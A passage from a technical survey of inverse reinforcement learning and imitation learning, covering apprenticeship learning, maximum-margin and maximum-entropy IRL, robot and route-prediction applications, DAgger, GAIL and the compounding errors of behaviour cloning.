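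Abbeel and Ng also compared the two algorithms on the same grids and found that they converged at similar rates, with the projection method slightly faster. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) derives a better theoretical rate for the max-margin method and cites their experiments as confirmation, but it reverses the experimental result.

### Five driving styles

The second experiment used a simulated motorway on which the learner's car always drove at 25 metres per second, faster than the other traffic. It could steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Five features recorded its position across the road, and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in its lane, with a distance of zero counting as a collision.

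One of the authors demonstrated each of five styles for two minutes. The "nice" driver avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, while the "nasty" driver hit as many cars as possible. Two other styles kept to the right-hand side. One went off the road to avoid cars, and the other drove off the road and came back to hit them. The last driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the traffic. After 30 iterations, Abbeel and Ng selected a policy for each style by inspection. These are some of their results, with the weights that had produced the selected policy:

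| Style | Expert's time in collision | Learner's time in collision | Collision weight | Middle-lane weight | Right-lane weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 | 0.008 | 0.032 |
| Nasty | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 | 0.049 | 0.058 |
| Right lane, nice | 0% | 0% | −0.106 | −0.039 | 0.093 |
| Right lane, nasty | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 | −0.067 | 0.059 |
| Middle lane | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 | 0.813 | −0.510 |

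The weights mostly make sense. The last two experts spent the same share of their time in collisions, so a count of collisions alone could not show that only one of them was trying to hit cars. The learner gave collisions a large weight for that driver and almost none for the other, who merely stayed in the middle lane.

Some of the matches were loose, however. The nasty expert spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, compared with 32% for the learner. No one had specified a true reward for any of the styles, so Abbeel and Ng could not measure how much of it the learner earned. They judged the driving to be qualitatively similar, and noted that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

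The traffic differed from run to run, so the learner had to handle situations that were not in the recording. But because the road, the car and the rules governing the traffic's movement stayed the same, this was a test of robustness in the source environment.

### Beating the expert

A learner that matches the expert's feature expectations does almost as well as the expert and, as Syed and Schapire put it, "almost as badly". Their method uses prior knowledge about the reward, so the learner can do better than the expert. The designer must define each feature so that more of it is never worse, for example by using the absence of a collision as a feature. The true reward weights are then zero or positive, and Syed and Schapire scale them to add up to 1.

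They describe the problem as a game. The learner chooses a mixture of policies, ψ, and an opponent chooses the weights that make the learner look worst compared with the expert. If both play as well as possible, the learner's advantage is

v* = max over ψ of min over w of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E]

The learner's guaranteed advantage over the expert can't be negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it is the same if the opponent has to choose the weights first. The learner can then reply with the best policy for those weights, which earns at least as much as the expert's. If some mixture of policies does better than the expert on every feature, the advantage is positive, and the learner can beat the expert without knowing the weights.

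In the example of the expert who takes the bridge on 70% of runs, suppose the designer knows that reaching the goal is good, time on the detour is bad, and nothing else matters. Always taking the bridge beats the expert on both features, and v* is about 0.05. If crossing the bridge might also be bad, because of a toll, always taking it does worse than the expert on that third feature. No policy then beats the expert on all three, so v* falls to zero and the learner goes back to taking the bridge on 70% of runs.

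A designer who is unsure whether a feature should raise or lower the reward can include both the feature and its negative. Syed and Schapire show that doing this for every feature forces the game's value, v*, to zero, so the learner imitates the expert. Ho and Ermon write Syed and Schapire's method and Abbeel and Ng's as the same game with different limits on the opponent. In Abbeel and Ng's version, the opponent can choose positive or negative weights, so any difference from the expert's feature expectations counts against the learner.

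To solve the game, Syed and Schapire start with equal weights and compute the best policy for those weights. They then reduce the weights of the features on which this policy does well compared with the expert, so that the next policy concentrates on the others. The final mixture gives each policy the same probability. The number of iterations grows with log k, compared with k log k in Abbeel and Ng's theorem.

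They compared this algorithm with the projection method in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road:

| Demonstrator | Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast | Projection method | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast | Game algorithm | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad | Expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
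| Bad | Projection method | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad | Game algorithm | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | Game algorithm | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The game algorithm improved on both experts. But after watching the bad driver, it got the same results as it did with no demonstration, so its improvement on that driver came from the designer's knowledge that speed is good and crashes are bad. If the bad driver had wanted to hit cars, as Abbeel and Ng's nasty driver did, the algorithm could not have learned this, because its assumptions rule out such a reward.

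### The learned reward as a classifier

Abbeel and Ng say in their abstract that "we may never recover the expert's reward function". In the projection method, the weights measure the remaining difference between the expert and the learner, so they shrink as the imitation improves. After a perfect match they are all zero, which is the useless solution that Ng and Russell had tried to avoid. The weights from each earlier round are needed only to produce a policy for the mixture.

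In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an Arbital essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano interprets the IRL step in each round as finding a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the policies found so far. The planner then looks for a policy that the classifier would label as the expert's. Christiano accepts that "reward function" is also a reasonable name, but prefers "classifier" because it implies less about the expert's goals.

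Christiano gives the example of a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star but the learner cannot. The classifier may learn that anyone who collects a star is human. A learner that tries to pass as human may then waste time chasing stars and score few points, even if it could have matched the human's score in another way. Christiano suggests that the human inspect the classifier and then demonstrate the game again without collecting stars. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee does not cover this case, since it assumes that the learner can do what the expert did.

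Closing the bridge creates the same problem. Suppose the expert always takes the bridge and the learner again starts with the detour. The projection method computes the weights (0.90, −2.44, 0.15) and finds a policy that matches the expert exactly. By the theorem, this policy earns as much as the expert under every reward built from these features. But the weights distinguish the expert from other drivers well while describing the goal poorly, because being on the detour is the clearest sign that a driver is not the expert.

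When the bridge closes, the policy fails because it keeps trying to cross. Planning again with the learned weights also fails, because the detour now scores −5.85 and staying at S scores 0. The learner therefore stays at S and earns a true reward of 0 instead of 0.66. Matching the expert's old feature expectations on the new map doesn't help much either, since no policy can spend time on the bridge. The closest mixture of policies takes the detour on only 8% of runs.

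If the designer had supplied only the goal feature, the same method would have given the goal a positive weight, and the learner would have taken the detour. Whether the weights transfer in this example therefore depends on which features the designer left out. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out more generally that if the reward function is not identified, it is uncertain how well and how safely an agent will perform in other tasks.

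In *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, on Arbital, Christiano distinguishes two aims for apprenticeship learning. A "liberal" learner tries to work out the expert's goals and pursue them, even if this leads it to behave very differently from the expert. A "conservative" learner tries to do at least as well as the expert under every preference in a large class, so it has to imitate the expert closely. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee is conservative in this sense. Christiano focuses on the conservative version because he does not trust inferred values to judge policies very different from the expert's.

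A conservative learner needs only a good classifier. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano compares this classifier to a generative adversarial network's discriminator, which is trained to tell real data from generated data. Adversarial imitation later built on the same idea. A learner facing a closed bridge has to be more liberal, because it must judge a road that the expert never took.

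## Rewards learned from drivers and robots (2006–2023)

Starting in 2006, researchers used learned rewards to plan in places where no expert had given a demonstration. Robots used these rewards to cross new terrain, and route planners used them for new trips.

### Maximum margin planning

Outdoor robots often use a perception system, which turns sensor readings into maps of slope, vegetation and obstacles, and a planner, which finds the path with the lowest total cost. Engineers used to hand-write the rule that turns these features into costs, adjusting it until the robot behaved well. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) instead learned the rule from an expert's paths.

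Each training example consists of a map with its features, a start, a goal and the expert's path. The reward of a path is a weighted sum w·f, where f counts how much of each feature the path contains. The learner looks for small weights that satisfy, for every alternative path on every map,

w·f(expert's path) ≥ w·f(alternative) + L(alternative) − slack

L is a loss, such as the number of map squares on the alternative path that are not on the expert's path. An alternative with 2 such squares must score at least 2 less than the expert's path, and one with 50 must score at least 50 less. Real demonstrations rarely satisfy every inequality, so the slack allows violations but penalizes them.

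There are too many alternatives to check one by one, but the learner only needs the one with the highest combined reward and loss. It finds this by adding the loss to the rewards, which makes the squares that the expert avoided more attractive, and running an ordinary planner. It then moves the weights towards the expert's feature counts and away from the planner's, and repeats the process.

Ratliff and colleagues wanted their algorithm to extrapolate to new maps and goals, so it pools examples from several maps, whereas Abbeel and Ng's algorithm matches an expert in one environment. Ratliff and colleagues assume only that planning with a reward function produces the right paths, not that the expert really has one.

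In one experiment, the learner was given a single example path on a satellite image and then planned a path across a different region. The planned path followed roads when the example had done so, and stayed hidden among trees when the example had been chosen for concealment. These results were qualitative. In a second experiment, which used laser data collected from a helicopter, the planned paths often matched the expert's on held-out regions, and they kept to roads even where they differed from the expert's.

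Ratliff and colleagues also trained a classifier to copy the expert's next step. It typically predicted 70–85% of steps correctly, but its paths were poor. If errors were independent, a classifier with 85% accuracy would get 20 steps in a row right only about 4% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unequal, since the planner had the whole map while the classifier had only local features and the distance and direction to the goal. The researchers also found it hard to design good features for the classifier. Still, this is a rare test of a copied policy and a learned reward on the same new terrain.

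### Footholds for a robot dog

LittleDog is a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with 12 motors. Even an expert struggles to choose all its footholds across rough ground, so in *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning, with Application to Quadruped Locomotion*, Kolter, Abbeel and Ng (2007) asked for smaller pieces of advice. In about ten minutes on a fairly easy practice board, the expert drew one path for the robot's body, picked out 20 poor footsteps and marked a better foothold for each.

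A marked foothold must have a higher reward than any other foothold within reach, and the body path must beat other body paths. Kolter and colleagues defined the reward of a body position as the average reward of the corresponding footholds, so both kinds of advice constrain the same weights. The robot then had to cross a much harder board:

| Advice used | Practice board | Harder board |
|---|---|---|
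| Path and footholds | 31.0 s | 35.3 s |
| Footholds only | 33.5 s | 45.7 s |
| Path only | Fell | Fell |
| None | 40.3 s | Fell |

The team had earlier spent several weeks tuning a controller by hand without significantly beating this result. But they tested on only one new board and did not include a copied policy in the comparison. The designers had chosen features for the slope and roughness under each foot and the stability of the robot's stance, and only the weights on these features were learned from the demonstrations, so much of the knowledge that carried over came from the designers.

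Kolter and Ng (2010), in *The Stanford LittleDog*, later described a system for crossing terrain the robot had not seen beforehand. That system also relied on rapid recovery and replanning, so its performance does not isolate the effect of the learned reward.

### When the features are missing

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to avoid hand-picking the reward's features. Their algorithm starts with a large collection of simple properties and builds features by combining the relevant ones with logical operations such as "and".

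They used a simulated highway with two experts. The "lawful" one did not speed in the right lane, and the "outlaw" sped but slowed down near police cars. A weighted sum of "fast" and "near police" cannot represent the outlaw's preferences, because it gives speed the same value everywhere. The reward needs a feature for being fast and near police at once. These are the results for the lawful expert:

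| Method | Wrong actions | Distance from expert's feature expectations | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.41 |
| Feature construction | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.31 |
| Boosted margin method | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.41 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.07 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.05 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.05 |

The share of wrong actions is a poor measure of driving here. Maximum margin planning gets only about four percentage points more actions wrong than feature construction, but drives at less than half the speed. Average speed can also mislead. The boosted version of maximum margin planning, which adds features as it learns and was given the speed feature at the start, matches the expert's average speed exactly but sometimes speeds in the right lane.

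Levine and colleagues say that the constructed features let a user transfer the reward to any new environment where the simple properties are defined. Their videos show the learned policies on a stretch of highway not used in training. The layout was new, but the task, the kind of car and the kind of road were the same.

### What the Stanford helicopter learned

The Stanford helicopter, a famous case of apprenticeship learning, is weak evidence for learning rewards. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) learned a model of the dynamics from a pilot's flights. They also tried to learn the weights of 24 reward features with the 2004 algorithm, but it generates a series of weights in the process of matching the expert, and many of these were unsafe to fly. The researchers therefore chose the weights by hand, adjusting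 those for the features on which the helicopter differed most from the pilot.

In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) used demonstrations to learn a flight path and a model of the helicopter's dynamics, but chose the reward themselves. The pilot flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and the researchers kept roughly the best five flights. Each flight was flawed in its own way, so the algorithm aligned them in time and inferred the trajectory the pilot had intended. It also used the flights to refine the dynamics model. The reward penalised the helicopter for leaving the trajectory, and the researchers found that a wide range of penalties worked. The helicopter flew as well as the pilot, and often better.

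### Maximum-entropy IRL

Flawed demonstrations are also a problem for maximum margin planning. The driver from the previous section crosses the bridge on 70% of runs and takes the detour on the rest, and no reward function can make each route better than the other. The slack lets the learner treat the detours as mistakes, but it may then predict that the driver always takes the bridge.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead gave every path a probability. Suppose first that each action has a certain outcome, as on a road map. Let f_ζ be the feature counts of a path ζ, and f̃ the expert's average feature counts. As in Abbeel and Ng's work, the learner has to match the expert on average:

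Σ P(ζ) f_ζ = f̃

Many sets of probabilities meet this condition. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), which spreads the probability as evenly as the condition allows. Any other choice would favour some paths without support from the feature counts.

This is a standard constrained maximisation. With a multiplier θ for each feature and a multiplier c for the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1, the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) must be zero:

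−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f_ζ + c = 0

Solving for P(ζ) gives

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f_ζ) over all paths. The multipliers turn out to be reward weights. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

To find θ, the learner makes the recorded paths as probable as possible. Their average log-probability is θ·f̃ − log Z(θ), and its gradient is

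f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f_ζ

The gradient of the log-probability is the expert's feature counts minus the learner's. If the expert drives more miles on motorways than the learner, the weight for motorways goes up. When each action's outcome is certain, the search can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one, because the log-probability has none. At the maximum the gradient is zero, so the feature counts match and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies.

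Suppose the only feature is the number of steps, which is 2 over the bridge and 4 by the detour. The driver who uses the bridge on 70% of runs averages 2.6 steps. With the weight θ at 0, the learner takes each route half the time and averages 3 steps, so the gradient is 2.6 − 3 = −0.4 and the weight falls. It settles at −0.42 per step, where the learner also takes the bridge on 70% of runs.

If the bridge starts taking 3 steps to cross, the same weight predicts that the driver will use it on 60% of runs. At 5 steps, the prediction is 40%. A clone of the driver's old choices would still predict 70% in both cases.

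An occasional detour is consistent with the model and only lowers the estimated cost of a step. If the driver in this example always took the bridge, the best-fitting cost would grow without limit unless the learner penalised large weights. But the method treats deviations as random, so if drivers avoid a road because they wrongly believe it is always congested, the learner will infer that they dislike the road.

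### The soft-optimal expert

Z(θ) includes every path, and the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by working backwards from the goal, one step at a time. In logarithms, the calculation is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

Here s′ is the state that action a leads to, and the sum runs over the actions available in s. These are the choice probabilities from Rust's study of bus engines, with σ = 1.

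A soft-optimal expert gives every available action some chance of being chosen, and that chance rises exponentially with Q. As σ increases, the expert goes from almost always taking the best action to choosing almost at random. This policy maximises the total reward plus σ times the entropy of the expert's choices, so researchers also call such an expert entropy-regularised.

The path formula and the soft-optimal expert can differ when outcomes involve chance. The 2008 formula weights an action by the average of the exponentiated rewards that may follow. Suppose one action gives a reward of 2 for certain and another gives 0 or 4 with equal probability. The weights are e² ≈ 7.4 and (1 + e⁴)/2 ≈ 27.8, so the formula predicts that the expert will choose the uncertain action 79% of the time. A soft-optimal expert averages the rewards before exponentiating, so it chooses each action equally often.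 Chance played no part in the road map used by Ziebart and colleagues, where turning left always led to the road on the left. They presented their formula as an approximation for cases where chance has little effect on behaviour, and Ziebart's 2010 thesis replaced it with a version that handles chance correctly.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

The data were GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and about 13,000 trips. Ziebart and colleagues discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the rest, or about 1,850 trips, and tested on 7,403. The road network had over 300,000 segments. They described each route with 22 features, which counted miles by road type, speed and number of lanes, and turns by kind.

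Each method received the start and destination of a test trip and had to predict the route:

| Method | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action model, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Action model, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |

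The action model also assumes a noisy driver, but it scores each turn by the single best route that follows. If three equally good routes lead to the destination and two of them begin with the same turn, the action model gives those two 25% each and the third 50%, while maximum entropy gives each a third. An equal split can also be wrong, since a driver may think of two routes that differ only by one side street as a single route. On the test trips, maximum entropy gave the real route a probability about 2.9 times as high as the action model did, based on average log-probabilities.

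The gains are statistically significant but modest. Simply assuming that drivers take the fastest route already predicts 72% of the distance.

One set of weights applied to every trip, even though the starts and destinations varied. The reward for taking a road is the same wherever the driver is going, and the destination only determines where the rewards stop accumulating. A policy has to change with the destination, because the best turn at a junction depends on where the driver is going. For a town with 10,000 junctions and three exits from each, a table of rewards has 30,000 entries, while a table of policies for every possible destination has 300 million. A policy that takes the destination as an input and generalises over it could be much smaller.

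Ziebart and colleagues made a similar argument against an earlier system that learned the probability of each turn directly. A road closure can alter those probabilities across the whole network, so such a system has to learn a separate set for every destination and every closure, from very few examples of each. They also expected their model to generalise to road networks it was not trained on. Both points are plausible, but they tested neither. Their experiments included no closures or second city, and none of the methods in the table copies a policy.

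### Google Maps

In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner (2015) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network. They noted that the learned reward transfers between scenarios only if they share the same features. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) applied this line of work to the world's roads. Their model had 200 million states, and they trained it on 110 million routes and tested it on 10 million.

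Planning was the bottleneck at this scale. Maximum-entropy IRL is slow because it accounts for every route to the destination, while maximum margin planning needs only the best one. Barnes and colleagues combined the two in an algorithm that treats the driver as soft-optimal for the next few steps and assumes the best route after that. With a horizon of ten steps, the algorithm gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than the full maximum-entropy method. They suggest that people may plan similarly, considering many nearby options and approximating the rest.

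A predicted route counted as correct only if it matched the real one exactly. In relative terms, accuracy was 15.9% higher for driving and 24.1% higher for mopeds and scooters than with a system that combined travel time with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6%.

The results for driving in nine test cities show where the gain came from:

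| Reward function | Parameters worldwide | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned | Not given | 42.7% |
| Weighted sum of features | 3,900 | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% |
| One number for each road link | 360 million | 49.3% |
| Network plus a number for each link | 360 million | 50.3% |

The neural network alone can score roads that weren't in its training data, and it gains 3.5 percentage points over the hand-tuned system. Adding a separate number for every link raises the gain to 7.6 points, but a number for a link in Nottingham is no use in Cairo, and a reward function with 360 million parameters isn't succinct.

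Some of those numbers do not describe preferences. In Nottingham, the map data marked a road as private because it had a gate, though the gate was never closed. The learner cancelled the mistaken cost with a large reward for that road. This improves predictions as long as the gate stays open. If someone closed it, the extra reward would favour a blocked road, like the spurious bonus for the bridge.

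Barnes and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each region and also tested the models in other regions. Accuracy dropped there, which they interpret as a sign that route preferences are local. The experiment tested transfer to new roads, and the result was evidence against a universal reward for driving.

Barnes and colleagues chose to learn a reward mostly for practical reasons. A server can compute and store every link's score once, then answer each request with a fast graph search. With a learned policy, it would have to run the policy again at every step of every requested route. They judged that this would take too much computation for many online services, so they did not compare their system with such a policy.

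### New goals and the same rules of motion

| Case | What changed between training and test | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoor robot | Region of the map, start and goal | Moves between neighbouring squares |
| LittleDog | Shape of the terrain | Robot, features and planners |
| Simulated highway | Stretch of road | Car and features |
| Pittsburgh taxis | Trips, with their starts and destinations | City, drivers and road network |
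| Google Maps, main test | Trips and dates | Road network |

The LittleDog experiment came closest to changing the dynamics, because the terrain affected which footholds the robot could reach. But the robot's legs worked as before, and the planner had a map of the new terrain board. In the other cases, the same action still had the same kind of result.

A policy copied from trips to one place fails when the destination changes, so these studies support learning a reward when goals vary. However, they are a weak check on whether the reward is correct. A potential-shaping bonus in the learned reward for each turn would not change the best route between any two places as long as the roads stayed the same, so even millions of new test trips could not reveal the error. The error would matter only if a turn began to lead somewhere else, as when the bridge closes, and researchers did not begin to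 test learned rewards under such changes until 2017.

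## Copying the policy in the environment where the expert was seen (2010–2025)

If the environment stays the same, a learner may not need a reward function, because it only has to act as well as the expert did there. Any advantage of a reward function must then come from robustness, such as recovering from small mistakes. From 2010 onwards, researchers worked out how much such mistakes can reduce performance, and found several methods that limit this loss but do not output a reward function.

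### How small mistakes add up

Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that a clone's total loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1. The clone's error rate, ε, is the probability that it chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. Supervised learning keeps ε low, but ε doesn't measure the clone's errors in other states.

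The first mistake can take the clone somewhere the expert never went. In the worst case, the clone never recovers and loses 1 on every remaining step. If ε_t is the chance of a mistake at step t, the expected loss is at most

Σ ε_t × (T − t + 1) ≤ T × Σ ε_t = εT²

The last step holds because the error rates for the T steps add up to Tε. These are the expected losses for an error rate of 0.1% at every step:

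| Steps | Each mistake costs 1 | No recovery after the first mistake | Bound εT² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Going from 100 to 200 steps doubles the loss if the clone recovers immediately, and nearly quadruples it if the clone never recovers. The loss reaches the bound when all the mistakes come at the start. A 10% chance of a mistake on the first of 100 steps, with none later, averages 0.1% per step, but the expected loss is 10% of 100, or 10.

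### Asking the expert again

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting the expert's advice in the states that the clone actually reaches. Their algorithm is called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Record the expert and train a clone.
2. Let the clone act, and ask the expert for the right action in each state it reached.
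3. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new clone on everything.
4. Repeat from step 2, and keep the clone that does best in validation.

To see why this helps, imagine that the expert takes over from the clone partway through a run. Let J_t be the average cost if the clone controls the first t steps and the expert controls the rest. J₀ is then the expert's cost and J_T is the clone's. The only difference between J_t and J_{t−1} is who acts at step t. If the clone disagrees with the expert there with probability ε_t, and a wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the difference is at most uε_t. Adding up the differences over all the steps gives

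J_T − J₀ ≤ uTε

Here ε is the error rate in the states the clone itself reaches, which DAgger reduces. With 100 steps, an error rate of 0.1% and u = 2, the expected loss is at most 0.2, compared with 10 under the earlier bound. But if even the expert can't recover from a mistake, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic in T again.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in two video games. One was a kart-racing game in which a human expert steered round a track floating in space, and the learner steered from a small image of the screen. More recordings did not improve the ordinary clone, because the expert's laps were all very similar and contained no examples of recovering from mistakes. After 15 rounds with one lap of data each, DAgger's clone never fell off the track.

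In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the ordinary clone often got stuck when it came right up against one. DAgger's early clones got stuck too, but the planner supplied the right action for those states, and later clones learned to get free. The best version covered about 3,000 units on stages that averaged 4,200 to 4,300.

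The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where the learner predicted each letter of a word from its image and the learner's guess for the previous letter. DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. Most of the input was the image, which a wrong guess could not change, so mistakes had little chance to compound.

DAgger never estimates a reward. It adds examples of recovery, and the price is an expert who stays available throughout training.

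### Clones against learned rewards

In 2013, Piot, Geist and Pietquin, in *Learning from Demonstrations*, asked directly whether it is worth estimating a reward function. They began with error bounds. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, a clone with error rate ε earns at most this much less than the expert:

2Cε/(1−γ)²

C is 1 if the training states are typical of the expert's long-run behaviour, and can be larger otherwise. The factor 1/(1−γ) corresponds to the task's length, so the penalty is again quadratic. With γ = 0.99 and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 200, which is already the largest possible gap between two policies.

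For the other route, Piot and colleagues used SCIRL, an IRL method that trains a classifier to find reward weights under which the expert's actions score highest. SCIRL must estimate the feature totals that follow each action. Its bound has an extra term for errors in these estimates and a constant that can exceed C. Piot and colleagues concluded that, in theory, estimating a reward only adds errors.

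However, the two bounds limit different things. The clone's bound applies to its loss under any reward, including the true one. SCIRL's bound limits how far the expert falls short of the best policy under the learned reward, which may differ from the true reward. A looser worst-case bound also doesn't necessarily mean worse results in practice.

Piot and colleagues then generated 100 random decision problems, each with 50 to 100 states and 5 to 10 actions. They gave a clone and two IRL methods a single recording of 50 to 500 steps. Which route won depended on the expert's true reward:

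| True reward | Better route |
|---|---|
| A separate random reward for every state and action | Cloning, as the recording got longer |
| Zero for at least 98% of state–action pairs | IRL |
| A random reward for each state, whatever the action | IRL |

Their explanation is that if every action has its own reward, the best choice depends mostly on the immediate reward, and a wrong choice does little lasting harm. When rewards are rare or depend only on the state, a wrong action can lead the agent away from them.

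But Piot and colleagues gave the IRL methods the exact dynamics for planning a policy from the learned reward, while the clone had only the recording of the expert. Because the clone stored a separate score for each state and action, its actions were guesses in states the expert hadn't visited. The evaluation weighted all starting states equally, including the unvisited ones, so some of IRL's advantage may have come from access to the dynamics.

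They also tested transfer by changing the transition probabilities while keeping the same possible next states for each action. With rare or state-based rewards and enough data, the IRL learners did better than even a perfect copy of the expert's old policy. With a separate reward for every action, the old policy stayed close to optimal and cloning was still the better choice. Learned rewards had therefore been tested under changed dynamics by 2013, though only on problems with at most 100 states.

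### Matching the expert's visits

Ho and Ermon asked why anyone should learn a cost function if the aim is only to imitate. Their answer uses ρ(s,a), the discounted number of times a policy takes action a in state s. These values are feature expectations with one feature for every state–action pair. The total cost of a policy is the sum of ρ(s,a) × c(s,a) over all pairs, where c(s,a) is the cost of taking action a in state s.

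Suppose that IRL can choose any cost function. It looks for costs that make the expert look as good as possible compared with the learner, while the learner looks for a policy with low cost and high entropy. This is a game:

max over c of min over π of [Σ c(s,a)(ρ_π(s,a) − ρ_E(s,a)) − entropy of π]

IRL can keep raising the cost of any action the learner takes more often than the expert, and lowering the cost of any action it takes less often. The game therefore settles only when the learner's visits, ρ_π, equal the expert's, ρ_E. The learned costs are the Lagrange multipliers that enforce this constraint.

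The visits also determine the policy, because an action's probability in a state is its share of the visits to that state. Reinforcement learning with the learned costs therefore recovers the expert's policy in every state the expert visited. For the driver who takes the bridge on 70% of runs, the detour must cost log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 more in total than the bridge route. Any costs with this difference reproduce the behaviour, however they divide it among the roads. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), a paper on imitation with several agents, still presents Ho and Ermon's method through this equivalence.

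Exact matching is impractical with limited data. In a large environment, most state–action pairs never appear in the recordings, so the learner would have to avoid them all. Ho and Ermon's method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), instead trains a neural network called a discriminator to tell the learner's state–action pairs from the expert's. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and collect its state–action pairs.
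2. Train the discriminator to output D(s,a), the probability that a pair came from the learner.
3. Treat log D(s,a) as a cost and improve the policy with a small reinforcement learning step.

### Why the discriminator makes a poor reward

For each pair, the best discriminator maximises ρ_π log D + ρ_E log(1 − D). Setting the derivative to zero gives

D(s,a) = ρ_π(s,a) / (ρ_π(s,a) + ρ_E(s,a))

If the learner produces a pair three times as often as the expert, D is 0.75, and the higher cost discourages the learner from producing it so often. Once the learner produces each pair as often as the expert does, D is 0.5 and the cost is log 0.5 ≈ −0.69 for every pair that the expert produces, so the discriminator no longer contains any information about the goal.

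Suppose a learner has matched the 70% driver and then plans with the final discriminator alone. Each step has a cost of −0.69, which is a reward of 0.69. With the bridge open, the detour earns 2.8 and the bridge route earns 1.4, so the learner takes the detour only because it is longer. With the bridge closed, ten failed attempts to cross earn 6.9, which is more than the learner would get for driving straight to the goal.

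In practice the match is never perfect, but what remains in the discriminator reflects the learner's latest faults. The weights in Abbeel and Ng's projection method shrink to zero for the same reason. (Adversarial IRL later changed the structure of the discriminator in order to recover a reusable reward.)

### GAIL against cloning

Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with cloning on nine simulated control tasks. They trained the experts by reinforcement learning on the true costs and took about 50 state–action pairs from each run. These are some of the scores, where higher is better:

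| Task | Recordings | Expert | Clone | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (robot arm) | 4 | −4.1 | −11.0 | −67.2 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 18 | −4.1 | −4.8 | −8.3 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 4 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,614 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 25 | 3,571 | 3,384 | 3,561 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 10,201 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 9,575 | 5,661 | 10,362 |

GAIL needed far fewer recordings than cloning for most of the walking robots, though cloning was better for the arm. But GAIL also needed practice in the simulator. For the humanoid, this took 75 million steps (1,500 rounds of 50,000), while 80 recordings contain only about 4,000 steps. Ho and Ermon say that the amount of practice was comparable to what reinforcement learning needed to train the expert from the true costs. Cloning needed no practice, which matters if the learner is a real robot that can fall over.

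### What each method can detect

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, explain the differences between imitation methods by what they compare. For example, a learner walking T = 100 steps along a cliff might have a 10% chance of stepping off at the start and then staying at the bottom. Cloning compares actions only along the expert's path, so the error ε, averaged over the 100 steps, is 0.1%. If whole runs are compared instead, ε is about 10%, because the learner is at the bottom about 10% of the time. The same policy's loss of about 10 is therefore εT² by the first measurement and εT by the second.

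| What the method compares | What it needs besides recordings | Worst-case loss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in the expert's states | Nothing | εT² | Behaviour cloning |
| Actions in the learner's states | The environment and the expert | εHT | DAgger |
| Whole runs | The environment | εT | GAIL |

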